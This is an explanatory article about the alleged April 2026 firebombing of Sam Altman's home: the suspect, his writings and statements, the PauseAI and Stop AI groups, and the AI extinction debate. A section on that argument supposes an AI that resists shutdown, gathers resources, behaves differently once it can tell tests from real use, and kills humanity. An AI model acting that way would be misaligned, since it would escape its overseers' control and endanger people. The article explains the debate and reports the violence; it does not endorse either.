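# The April 2026 Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home

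## Sam Altman, OpenAI and the fear of extinction from AI

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI. It set fire to an outside gate and hurt nobody. Soon afterwards, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. California prosecutors have charged him with attempted murder and other crimes, and he has pleaded not guilty. He also faces federal charges.

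Police say they took from the suspect a document attacking AI and the people who run AI companies. Lozano and Oyekanmi reported in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) that, according to court papers, its author wrote of "our impending extinction". The phrase comes from a debate about extinction from AI that researchers, protesters and executives, including Altman, had been having for years.

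### Altman and OpenAI

Altman turned 41 that month. He left Stanford University after two years to start a smartphone company, and was president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, from 2014 to 2019. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit with Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others, and he became its chief executive in 2019.

OpenAI builds large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks on a computer. It released its best-known product, the chatbot ChatGPT, in November 2022, and by the company's count it drew more than a million sign-ups in five days. OpenAI's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines, roughly, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

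ChatGPT made Altman famous outside the technology industry, and he became one of the industry's main spokesmen. In May 2023 he testified about AI oversight before a US Senate subcommittee and toured 22 countries, meeting leaders including those of Britain, France and India. That November OpenAI's board dismissed him for not being "consistently candid". Employees and investors protested, and he returned within five days under a new board. Dario Amodei at Anthropic and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind run rival laboratories of comparable importance, but by the spring of 2026 Altman was probably the one person most of the public associated with AI.

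He had also talked about the danger from the beginning. In 2015 he cited concerns about AI safety, including the threat to human existence, as one reason for founding OpenAI. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organiser of the protest group Stop AI criticised him for his well-known joke that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be some "great companies" first. To people who feared AI, then, Altman had both acknowledged the danger and helped bring it closer.

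### The extinction argument

Extinction risk from AI is the claim that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all people. The argument for it has several steps, and a person can accept one step and reject the next.

The fear begins with the attempt by several companies to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly every kind of mental work. One quick way to get there would be to automate AI research. Each system could then design a better one, and AI might soon surpass human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about this for some two decades, argued in a March 2023 essay for TIME that the trouble starts after AI passes human intelligence. He wrote that the thresholds may not be obvious, so a laboratory could cross one without knowing.

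The fear of extinction from AI also concerns the goals of AI systems, where a "goal" is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not it has feelings or awareness. Developers adjust billions of numbers inside a modern AI model until its outputs score well in training, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then test the result. Good training scores are better evidence of how a system behaves in training than of how it will behave in situations nobody tried, or once it is capable enough to tell a test from real use.

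The last step is loss of control. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps running and has more resources, and people who can switch it off could prevent both. If the system is much more capable than they are, they may be unable to stop it. It could then wipe out humanity deliberately, for instance to prevent people from building a competing AI, or as a side effect of using the world in a way that leaves no room for people. Campaigners often compare the second possibility to the way humans have wiped out many less intelligent species without particularly meaning to.

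Some versions of the argument don't depend on the AI's goals. The Stop AI organiser argued that the hardware of a self-maintaining AGI would need conditions lethal to humans, such as extreme temperatures, and that over a long enough period the components that best secured those conditions would multiply, whatever goals the system as a whole was built to have. The organiser used this argument to defend the group's press release, which had put the chance of extinction above 99%. A reader replied that only a fringe minority believes that number, even among people who worry about AI. The organiser did reject the press release's suggestion that AGI might arrive within the year.

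Sceptics dispute different steps of the argument. Some doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence soon, or at all. Others accept that they could but see no reason why a superintelligent system would resist being switched off, and expect developers to find and fix faults as engineers have done with earlier technologies. The systems in question do not exist yet, so experiments on today's models give both sides only indirect evidence. Much therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. Stop AI argues that nobody should build an AGI because nobody can prove in advance that it will stay safe forever. That conclusion follows only if one thinks the risk is large enough, or the benefits small enough, to require such proof, a standard few technologies could meet.

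### Who holds it

Some leaders of the AI industry have also expressed this fear. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement for people to sign. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, Ilya Sutskever, and its chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed the methods behind modern AI, are listed first among the signatories.

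The sentence committed nobody to anything specific, which is probably why so many people could sign it. Two months earlier another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, had published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed that letter. Altman did not, and he complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Fortune recalled in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). The heads of the leading laboratories agreed in public that their field might cause human extinction, and they went on building the technology. They usually argue that someone will build it anyway, so it had better be people who take the danger seriously. Their critics see the signatures as a confession. In September 2026, five months after the attack, Altman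 moved some way towards the critics by publicly agreeing with Amodei's call to slow the development of advanced AI.

Yudkowsky had refused to sign the six-month letter for the opposite reason to Altman's. He thought it understated the problem and asked for too little. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, set out their full case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, every human being will die. They propose an international agreement, enforced by governments, to halt the work. The book presents the fear of extinction from AI in its most certain form. Critics who argued that such talk drives people to violence named Yudkowsky within days of the attack.

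By then, milder forms of the view had spread well beyond computer science. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on superintelligence. Its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* included the actor Stephen Fry, who warned of a power that people could neither understand nor control.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

Two protest groups grew out of this fear, and Moreno-Gama had joined public online forums belonging to both, as Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). Each group says he was never a member. The groups have easily confused names but different goals and methods.

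PauseAI is the older and larger group. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023, after putting his job on hold, and its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It now has national chapters in many countries and a separate American organisation, PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore. The six-month letter inspired PauseAI's name, and according to Goldman the Future of Life Institute is its largest single funder. According to its *About Us*, PauseAI aims to pause the development of the most advanced AI until it can be proved safe and is under democratic control.

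A more detailed proposal by PauseAI (2024) would have governments sign a treaty and set up an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would need the agency's approval before starting large training runs. They could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. One test for "more powerful" is whether training takes more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations. Narrow tools, such as software for detecting cancer in medical images, would stay legal.

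Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI as a breakaway group in 2024. Elmore told Goldman that she threw them out of PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in protest. Stop AI demands a permanent ban. In a written proposal that was in circulation by September 2025, it calls on governments to shut down all work on general-purpose models, destroy every existing one at or above the level of GPT-4, and dissolve the companies that make them. By the spring of 2026, that threshold would have covered nearly every leading chatbot on the market. The group also wants to eventually phase out any neural network whose training took more than 10^12 operations. An ordinary laptop can do that many in seconds, so the limit, taken literally, would cover practically all modern AI, although the group says in the proposal that it does not necessarily want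 to ban all of it.

Both groups had ruled out violence before April 2026, though the evidence for PauseAI's exact wording is slightly weaker. In PauseAI's undated code of conduct, protesters pledge to obey the law and not to commit or provoke physical or verbal aggression, because violence is "the quickest way to undermine our message". The wording could be later than the attack, but PauseAI was already directing protesters to a code of conduct in October 2024, and its expulsion of Stop AI's founders over much milder law-breaking also suggests that it already opposed violence.

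Stop AI had ruled out violence by October 2024. Before a sit-in at OpenAI's gate that month, the organiser quoted earlier wrote that the group refused to work with any activist who had other plans. In its proposal, the group writes, "We will never turn violent," and promises to condemn anyone who does. Two months before the attack, UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) quoted a line from the group's website calling non-violent resistance "the only answer". The group endorses civil disobedience: blocking entrances, getting arrested and arguing in court that a small crime was necessary to prevent a greater harm. Its reasons for avoiding violence are largely practical. It cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, which found that peaceful campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones.

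Stop AI writes that if AGI is a year or two away, people must do "everything possible, short of violence" to prevent it. But in late 2025, Kirchner reportedly proposed giving up non-violence and allegedly assaulted a colleague in the dispute that followed. Stop AI says it removed both founders that year.

### Other complaints about AI

Most people who dislike AI do so for reasons unrelated to extinction. They worry that it will take their jobs, or that a new data centre will raise electricity bills and use local water. Parents worry about what chatbots tell their children, and writers and artists object that companies trained models on their work without permission or payment. These harms have already happened or could plausibly be caused by existing products, and they have familiar remedies in labour law, planning rules, product liability and copyright. A person angry about a data centre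 may think the extinction argument is science fiction, or even a way for companies to advertise how powerful their products are.

In practice the two overlap. Stop AI's proposal also contains demands about deepfakes, surveillance and the right of professions to vote AI tools out of their work. PauseAI supports a ban on training with copyrighted material, partly for copyright reasons and partly to slow progress towards superintelligence. When Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, launched the 2023 statement, he treated the two as separate problems that needed attention at the same time, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. The distinction matters in this case because the phrase in the court papers is about extinction. The general hostility to AI that opinion polls measure is much broader than the belief that prosecutors attribute to Moreno-Gama.

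### Timeline

All dates are in 2026.

- **Week of 6 April:** The New Yorker published a critical profile of Altman, who later suggested that it might have played a role in the attack, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026).
- **10 April:** The attack on Altman's home took place before dawn, and police arrested Moreno-Gama at OpenAI's headquarters. Altman replied in a blog post after the attack.
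- **12 April:** There was gunfire near Altman's house.
- **13 April:** State and federal prosecutors announced charges, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder in Altman Attack* (2026).
- **14 April:** Moreno-Gama made his first appearance in state court. His lawyers spoke of "an acute mental health crisis", in the words of Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).
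- **5 May:** He pleaded not guilty to the state charges.
- **About 12 May:** A San Francisco judge, Kenneth Wine, ordered him to stay in custody until trial, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*.
- **11 June:** News came out that police were looking for a young woman who might have helped him, in SFist's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).
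- **8 July:** At a further state hearing his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, as ABC7 San Francisco reported in *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).
- **19 August:** The date that the judge set, at the July hearing, for the preliminary hearing, at which a California judge decides whether the evidence is enough to send a felony case to trial.

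## From Texas to the arrest at OpenAI's headquarters

The fullest public account of the attack is the criminal complaint, the sworn federal filing that sets out the grounds for the charges against Moreno-Gama. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI special agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) relied on surveillance video and on reports from police officers and witnesses, and included only the facts that seemed necessary to justify an arrest. The complaint's claims are allegations, but it reproduces stills from cameras at both scenes, so readers can compare some of the agent's descriptions with the pictures.

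The complaint deals almost entirely with the hour and a half between the attack and the arrest. Most public information about the weeks before comes from state prosecutors' allegations and records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle.

### The journey to San Francisco

At the bail hearing in May, Assistant District Attorney Heather Trevisan told the judge that Moreno-Gama had "planned for weeks". According to Courthouse News, she said he planned to rent a car, get a gun and ammunition, drive from Texas to California, find Altman and his business, and buy kerosene. Her reported remarks don't specify when the planning began. A car rental leaves a dated record, and a gun purchase often does, so prosecutors should be able to show how long the preparations took if the case goes to trial.

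Her office had made some of these allegations a month earlier. In *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026), the San Francisco District Attorney alleged that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas with a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets, and that he acquired multiple containers of kerosene. The office also alleged that he had either acquired the Molotov cocktail or made it himself. By the bail hearing, Trevisan was referring to people who "build" Molotov cocktails.

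Federal officials also described a planned attack. The U.S. Attorney's Office announcement *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) states that, according to the complaint, Moreno-Gama had travelled to San Francisco "in order to kill" Altman. That goes slightly further than the sworn text, in which Villalobos wrote that Moreno-Gama travelled from Texas to California and threw the device, and separately that the document police took from him contained a statement that he had "killed/attempted to kill" Altman. The purpose of the journey is a natural inference from these two statements.

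In ordering Moreno-Gama held, Judge Kenneth Wine cited the "lengthy" time he had allegedly spent planning. The judge was deciding whether Moreno-Gama could be safely released, not whether he was guilty.

The earliest firm dates come from hotel records. He checked in to the Union Square Plaza Hotel in central San Francisco on 6 April, according to SFist's summary of the Chronicle's reporting. Houston is about 1,900 miles away by road, a drive of nearly 30 hours, so if he drove the whole way he must have left Texas by 5 April, and probably a day or two earlier.

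He then spent the night of 8 April at an inn in Redding, a city in the far north of California more than 200 miles from San Francisco. On 9 April he was back at the Union Square hotel, and the attack came before dawn the next morning. Authorities have not said why he went to Redding or what he did there. His lawyers say he was seriously ill at the time, so he may not have had much of a reason. The published details of the records don't show whether he travelled alone.

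### The throw

Villalobos alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses, both of which Altman owned. It started a fire on top of the driveway gate of one of them, and he fled. The stills show a hooded figure approaching the driveway with the device, throwing it and running off. The Associated Press, in *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), described the gate as metal and the fire as small.

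Several other accounts give a different time or point of impact. OpenAI's corporate security team sent employees a message about the attack, which WIRED reported and Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, quoted. Altman gave his version in a blog post, which the technology site The Decoder summarised. Luke Martin, a deputy chief of the San Francisco police, spoke at a news conference on 13 April, which the Houston television station KPRC covered in *Houston-area man facing federal charges for attack targeting OpenAI founder Sam Altman* (2026).

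| Account | Time given for the attack | What the device did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal complaint (Villalobos) | about 3:37 a.m. | set fire to the top of a driveway gate |
| San Francisco District Attorney | 3:30 a.m. | no point of impact given |
| OpenAI's message to staff (Mission Local) | about 3:45 a.m. | "landed nearby and extinguished" |
| Altman's blog post (The Decoder) | 3:45 a.m. | bounced off the house |
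| Police news conference (KPRC) | about 4:12 a.m. | started flames, which witnesses put out |

The 4:12 figure is almost certainly when police responded. On the day of the attack, Norman-Diamond (2026), writing for Fox News, quoted police as stating that officers "responded" at approximately 4:12. Between that statement and the coverage of the news conference, the response time seems to have become the time of the attack. The three earlier times are within fifteen minutes of each other and could all be rounded versions of the same moment. The most precise of them, 3:37, may well come from a camera's clock, although Villalobos doesn't give a source for it.

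If 3:37 is right, about 35 minutes passed before police responded, and no official has publicly explained the gap. The people at the house may have dealt with the fire before anyone called the police. SFist (2026) reported that the call was "regarding a fire investigation", which would make sense if the fire was already out.

The 35-minute difference also changes how long he had to reach OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away. If he left at 4:12 and arrived at 5:00, he had 48 minutes, enough time if he walked briskly. If he left at 3:37, he had more than 80 minutes, enough to walk there comfortably or stop somewhere on the way. Police say he fled the house on foot. Prosecutors say he had rented a car, but none of the accounts of the night explains where it was or how he crossed the city.

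The evidence that the bottle hit the gate is stronger than the evidence that it hit the house. Besides the stills, there is a recording of a police dispatcher telling officers that someone had thrown "a Molotov cocktail slash sticky bomb" at Altman's gate, which ABC quoted in *20-year-old arrested after throwing Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home* (Pena, 2026). A sticky bomb is an explosive that clings to its target, and no later account supports that detail. Altman's version could also be true if the bottle struck a wall before landing on the gate. ABC7 San Francisco reported in July that, according to prosecutors, the suspect threw it over a fence, which would also put it close to the building. Altman may have been repeating what his guards first told him. He posted within hours, and by 5 May officials still had not said whether he was home during the attack, according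 to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

KPRC reported that witnesses put out the flames, while The Decoder reported that security staff did. These are probably the same people. The state has charged Moreno-Gama with trying to murder a guard as well as Altman, so at least one guard was at the house. OpenAI's wording, "landed nearby and extinguished", makes it sound as if the device went out on its own.

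All sides agree that the physical damage was slight. OpenAI's message called it "minimal", nobody was hurt, and the gate is the only thing these accounts describe as burning. At the bail hearing, Courthouse News reported, the defence asked the judge to give weight to the absence of injuries, while Trevisan said it was "frankly luck" that nobody had been injured or killed. Wine's view was closer to Trevisan's, calling it extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently".

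### The headquarters and the arrest

Officers on duty had a description of the suspect before he reached OpenAI's headquarters, according to SFist. The police department also emailed a photograph to all its officers that morning. Mission Local obtained the photograph, which shows a young man in a hooded top and sweatpants standing in front of a white SUV and holding what looks like a bottle.

Officers arrested him soon after five o'clock, less than an hour after police responded to the fire and about an hour and a half after the attack. They must therefore have recognised him from the photograph sooner than Mission Local reported when it wrote "a couple hours later".

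According to Villalobos, he arrived at the headquarters, in the Mission Bay district, at about 5:00 a.m. Stills from there show a man taking kerosene out of a backpack, carrying a chair up to the glass doors and hitting them with it. Another still shows security staff approaching him while he holds the kerosene. KPRC reported that he had "returned" to the area, which would imply an earlier visit, but the other accounts don't mention one, and KPRC may have used the word loosely.

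The guards said he told them that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. This wording is Villalobos's paraphrase, given "in sum and substance", of what the guards told investigators. A dispatch recording from the time, quoted by Pena, gives some support to the threat to burn the building. In it, a dispatcher relayed a report from security that a man was threatening to burn down the building and was holding a jug that he claimed contained kerosene. The quoted part of the recording does not include a threat to kill.

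SFist reported that police responded at 5:07, seven minutes after his arrival by Villalobos's estimate. In a message to staff, quoted by WIRED and then by the technology news site Slashdot, OpenAI also said that security made contact with him outside the building before the arrest. The San Francisco District Attorney credits the guards with stopping him from getting in. None of these accounts describes the doors breaking or a fire starting. Officers recognised the man as the suspect from Altman's house and detained him, according to a police department announcement on social media and a wire story published by the Florida radio station WDBO.

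Villalobos listed the items they took from him as incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a blue lighter and the document. The complaint doesn't give the number of devices or describe them, but the plural suggests that he had kept some in reserve after the attack on the house. He also had the kerosene and lighter with him when the guards confronted him.

The clothing is one unresolved detail in the identification. Mission Local described the hooded top in the emailed photograph as light-coloured. The Associated Press described dark clothes in the stills from Altman's house, and the dispatcher at five o'clock relayed a description of a man all in black. The camera is the most likely explanation, because security cameras that use infrared light at night often make dark fabric look pale. Villalobos compared an image from each place and concluded that Moreno-Gama "appeared to be" the offender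 at both.

Other evidence also supports his identification as the attacker. Police arrested him at OpenAI's headquarters with incendiary devices and a document, under his own name, stating that the writer had killed or tried to kill Altman. Villalobos adds that the defendant appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas on the day of the attack. The complaint does not give the time of the email, so it is unclear whether he sent it before or after the attack. In the reported hearings, his lawyers have focused on his state of mind.

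Witnesses told Mission Local that at 9:30 a.m. several police vehicles were still near the headquarters and tape closed off the area. Moreno-Gama was in the county jail by about 1 p.m. Investigators had not settled on a motive in the first hours after the arrest. Pena reported that sources with knowledge of the investigation told ABC News the attack could involve a mental health crisis, a current or former employee with a grievance, or some form of domestic terrorism.

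### The gun in the hotel room

Two days after the attack, a housekeeper at the Union Square Plaza Hotel found a gun in a room registered to Moreno-Gama, according to Chronicle reporting that SFist summarised in June. The hotel reportedly called police "back" to the building, which suggests that officers had already been there. If so, they had either not searched the room or not searched it thoroughly.

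The find may explain how the San Francisco District Attorney could allege, a day later, that he had brought a gun from Texas. At the bail hearing, Trevisan said for the prosecution that the defendant wanted to kill the people in the house "or to flush them out and kill them when they left", Courthouse News reported. Yet Villalobos listed no gun or knife among the things officers took from the defendant at the headquarters. If that list is complete and he had only one gun, he left it at the hotel when he set out for Altman's house. According to the complaint, he also ran after the throw rather than waiting for anyone to come out. Neither point rules out an intention to kill with the fire itself, but on the evidence made public so far, they make it harder to support the claim that he planned to kill people as they left.

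On 13 April, FBI agents searched his home in Spring, a suburb of Houston. KPRC reported that they had a warrant, and the Associated Press reported that they stayed for several hours. Neither reported what the agents found.

### The woman who called the hotel

On 8 April, the day Moreno-Gama left for Redding, a young woman phoned the San Francisco hotel and asked for a late checkout for him. The call led police to consider whether he had been coordinating with someone, and they wanted to know who she was, according to SFist's summary of the Chronicle's reporting. SFist called her a possible co-conspirator.

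The published evidence for that is thin. The call shows that somebody knew where he was staying and wanted to help him keep the room for a few more hours. A friend, a relative or someone he had met on the trip could have made it without knowing anything about an attack. The call would be stronger evidence if investigators could show that she travelled with him to Redding, or that she helped him get the kerosene or the gun, but none of the reported records connects her to either. The complaint, the District Attorney's announcement and Trevisan's reported remarks in May all describe a man acting alone.

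By the summer, police do not appear to have identified her publicly, and prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone else. ABC7 San Francisco's report on the 8 July hearing, nearly a month after news of the search, mentions neither her nor a second suspect.

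## The document and what is known of the suspect's motives

The document that police say they took from Moreno-Gama is the most direct evidence of his motives, but very little of it is public. Villalobos quoted two titles, the opening of a letter and three short passages, and summarised the rest in a few lines. Most of what is known about Moreno-Gama's thinking comes from earlier sources: messages on the group-chat platform Discord, a series of online essays, and a podcast interview he gave about ten weeks before the attack.

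### The three parts of the document

The first part is titled "Your Last Warning", followed by Moreno-Gama's name. Besides claiming to have killed or tried to kill Altman, the writer said, according to Villalobos, that if he was going to urge others to kill and commit crimes, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was "fully sincere". This part lists names and addresses, apparently of AI companies' board members, chief executives and investors. Local News Matters (2026), a Bay Area news site, reported that he also asked others to join his movement, though nothing published so far suggests that he had one.

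The second part, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", discusses the danger AI poses to humanity. Villalobos described it in only one sentence, so its arguments are unknown. They might repeat the case that Yudkowsky and others make or be much stranger, and the difference would be important in judging the writer's state of mind.

The third part is a letter addressed to Altman "if you make it". The writer told him that surviving "by some miracle" would be a divine sign that he should redeem himself.

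This wording suggests that he wrote the document before the attack, or at least before he knew its outcome. It also suggests that he expected his victim to die, since he thought survival would take a miracle. This is probably the best published evidence that he intended to kill, and it is hard to reconcile with the defence's position. On 5 May his public defender, Diamond Ward, blamed a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm" (Newsday, 2026).

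Still, throwing a single bottle at a driveway gate was not a reliable way to kill anyone. The suspect may have expected the fire to spread, or he may have written the letter with a different attack in mind, perhaps one using the gun from his hotel room.

He apparently emailed a version of the document to people at his former college in Texas on the day of the attack. This makes sense if he wanted to inspire others, since a copy he only carried with him would have gone straight to the police. But people at a Texas college are not an obvious audience for a call to attack AI executives. He may have used the addresses he had, or wanted to explain himself to these people. The complaint doesn't identify them or specify whether their version included the list of names.

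### How he came to fear AI

Neighbours in Spring told Lozano and Oyekanmi that the owners of Moreno-Gama's home were "very nice people" involved in their church. He worked part-time at a pizzeria and took classes at a community college. His parents said he had never been arrested, according to Bloomberg Government, and his lawyers told the court he had no criminal history.

It is unclear whether he was still a student in April. His lawyers and several news reports describe him as attending college, but Villalobos referred to a "former" college. He was in his second year of high school when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so he would normally have graduated in 2025 and had little time to attend more than one college. Dropping out over the winter would fit his lawyers' account of a decline, but Villalobos may have used "former" loosely.

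The fullest account of the suspect's background is his own. In late January 2026, when he was 19, he spoke remotely to Andy Mills, the host of a podcast about the AI debate. An edited recording came out on 16 April as The Last Invention's *Sam Altman's Attacker, In His Own Words* (2026). Mills introduced him as "Discord Dan" and learned only after the arrest that he was the suspect. Mills also wrote about the conversation for The Free Press, in *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman* (2026).

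By this account, he got an iPad at about ten and was soon arguing with strangers under YouTube videos. He watched clips of the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and later became a supporter of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. When ChatGPT came out, he thought it was wonderful because he could use it to cheat at school. He then became curious about how it worked and came across videos of Yudkowsky and two other prominent campaigners on AI risk, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy.

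He told Mills that he had hoped Yudkowsky was wrong. He liked watching debates and waited for someone to give a simple, solid answer to the extinction argument, but he thought the replies he found were fallacious or beside the point. He began raising the subject in comment sections, then with his parents and other people he knew, and admitted that he became annoying about it. His mother suggested that he join an organisation, and he said he joined PauseAI in 2024. He seems to have meant its public Discord server, since the group says he had no other involvement.

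In January, his views were close to the mainstream of the movement. He said he didn't oppose AI in general and called himself an "AI safetyist". When Mills asked whether he mainly feared economic disruption, an AI-backed dictatorship or extinction, he chose extinction. He argued that most people would refuse to cross a bridge if engineers gave it a 25% chance of collapsing, yet AI companies were taking a similar risk with everyone's lives and nobody had voted for it. He wanted regulation, perhaps with a cap or a moratorium on new data centres.

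The suspect probably had political interests besides AI. The podcast episode *The First Anti-AI Firebombing* covers his fear of superintelligence, but its hosts also describe his newsletter as promoting "IQ nationalism". The term suggests a politics based on ranking nations or their people by intelligence. Nothing like it appears in the published parts of the document.

### What he said about violence

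His known statements about violence before the attack cover about four months, and he contradicted himself.

The suspect posted only 34 messages on PauseAI's server in about two years, by the group's count. On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act", according to Goldman. A moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, as reported in The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). His message doesn't mention violence, and people say similar things before a march or a petition. His username, "Butlerian Jihadist", gave it a darker tone. The name refers to the war in the *Dune* novels in which humanity destroys its thinking machines, though many people who worry about AI joke about *Dune*.

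He was more direct on Stop AI's forum. After introducing himself, he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says he stopped posting once he got a firm yes. The exchange has no published date, but it must have taken place before late January, because Mills's team found him through it. One of the team's reporters then sent him a private message asking him to elaborate. He answered that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", according to Longview (2026), the company that makes the podcast. He was referring to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in 2024.

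In the interview he mostly backed away from this. He said people should exhaust peaceful means such as protesting and sharing information "before we even think about violence". He called the Luigi remark a provocation that nobody should take too literally. According to Longview's written account, he made the remark privately, to a single reporter who had asked what he meant. His explanation would be more convincing if the remark had been a public post, as Mills described it during the interview.

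Mills also asked whether people had to stop extinction by whatever means necessary. After a long pause he replied, "I'll say no comment." When asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because AI executives had unlimited resources and one person would not have much effect. He said he understood the frustration of people who might advocate it, but thought it wasn't practical or worth the risk. He added that few people would actually do it.

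He rejected killing Altman, but his reasons in the published recording were almost all practical. He said he disagreed with what Mangione was accused of, though in the same answer he called it "interesting" that many people had been able to excuse it. Unlike a moral objection to murder, a practical one may disappear if the person finds a plan he thinks would work.

Moreno-Gama also published six long essays on Substack, a newsletter platform, between January and March. One of them, "A Eulogy for Man", argued that when an advanced civilisation meets a less advanced one, conquest and genocide often follow, and that a few insecure men had decided to run this risk for everybody. He asked whether people should lie back and let it happen. According to the extracts in The Decoder, he then described a Warrior and a Martyr. The Warrior is ready to die and to kill for his ideas, and goes to war because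 he believes the world will benefit. Moreno-Gama asked his readers to follow the spirit of these figures, and hoped to meet them again in another life.

Of everything he is known to have published before April, this essay comes nearest to endorsing violence. It names no target and proposes no act, and the Warrior in the extracts is a soldier rather than an assassin. It is easy to read as a farewell now, but before the attack most readers would probably have seen an overwrought essay by a teenager. The published reports place it only within the three months. If he wrote it in March, it would suggest that his views had hardened since the interview, but if he wrote it in January, he was praising people who kill for ideas at about the time he told Mills that killing was impractical.

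### The decline in his health

About two weeks to a month after the interview, Moreno-Gama began seeing a psychiatrist. Ward told the court in May that he had sought treatment for problems including psychosis. She said he had more than one diagnosis, but reports of the hearing don't list them. In April his parents said that he had recently had a "mental illness crisis" and that they had been trying to get him effective treatment.

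The table puts his statements and the reported illness on one timeline.

| Date | Beliefs and statements about violence | Reported health |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From late 2022 | becomes interested in AI, then convinced by the extinction argument (The Last Invention) | nothing reported |
| 2024 | joins PauseAI's public server | nothing reported |
| 3 December 2025 | posts that it is "time to actually act"; ambiguous (Goldman) | nothing reported |
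| By late January 2026 | asks Stop AI's forum about discussing violence; sends the "Luigi-ing" message, an apparent endorsement (Longview) | nothing reported |
| Late January | puts peaceful means first; rejects killing Altman as impractical; won't comment on "whatever means necessary" | "earnest, cogent", in Mills's opinion |
| February | publishing essays (January to March) | starts seeing a psychiatrist (Courthouse News) |
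| Weeks before 10 April | plans the attack, prosecutors say | a "recent" crisis, his parents say |
| 10 April | carries a document urging others to kill, Villalobos alleges | acute psychosis, his lawyer says (ABC7 San Francisco) |

His fear of extinction began years before any reported illness. He had joined PauseAI's server by 2024, and nobody has publicly described him as unwell before the winter of 2025–26. The talk of violence started only about two months before he saw a psychiatrist. This gap is weak evidence that the talk was unrelated to illness, because psychosis often begins in the late teens or early twenties and people commonly go months without treatment. Ward has not publicly said when the decline began.

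Mills is a journalist who met Moreno-Gama once, remotely, so his impression is useful but limited. The recording is decent evidence that Moreno-Gama could follow an argument and answer questions in January, but it can't show his condition by April. His family and lawyers say that during those ten weeks he was getting worse, or at least not getting effective help.

The medical claims come from the defence and the family, and have become more specific over time. In April his lawyers spoke of an acute mental health crisis, in May Ward listed psychosis among his problems, and in July she said that he had been acutely psychotic at the time of the attack. This could reflect better information, since the judge had granted a request for a mental health evaluation on 5 May, or the needs of the defence. Prosecutors complained in May that most of the doctor's report they had received was blacked out.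 By July, though, the court had heard that he had a diagnosis that can qualify a defendant for treatment instead of prosecution, which makes it less likely that the illness is only a claim by his lawyers.

KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held* reports that his lawyers also say he is autistic. In the interview he had described himself, perhaps jokingly, as "a bit autistic" in the way he went on about AI at home. Autism might help explain why he became so absorbed in the subject. But it is a lifelong condition and not a form of psychosis, so it can't explain why a person who called killing impractical in January would attempt it in April.

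### Politics, illness or both

Prosecutors see the attack as an attempt to kill Altman because of his work. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins pointed to the hatred of AI and of Altman in Moreno-Gama's writings. Matt Cobo, the acting head of the FBI in San Francisco, called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious", according to 1News (2026). U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian was more cautious at first, saying on 13 April that his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an aim to change public policy or coerce officials.

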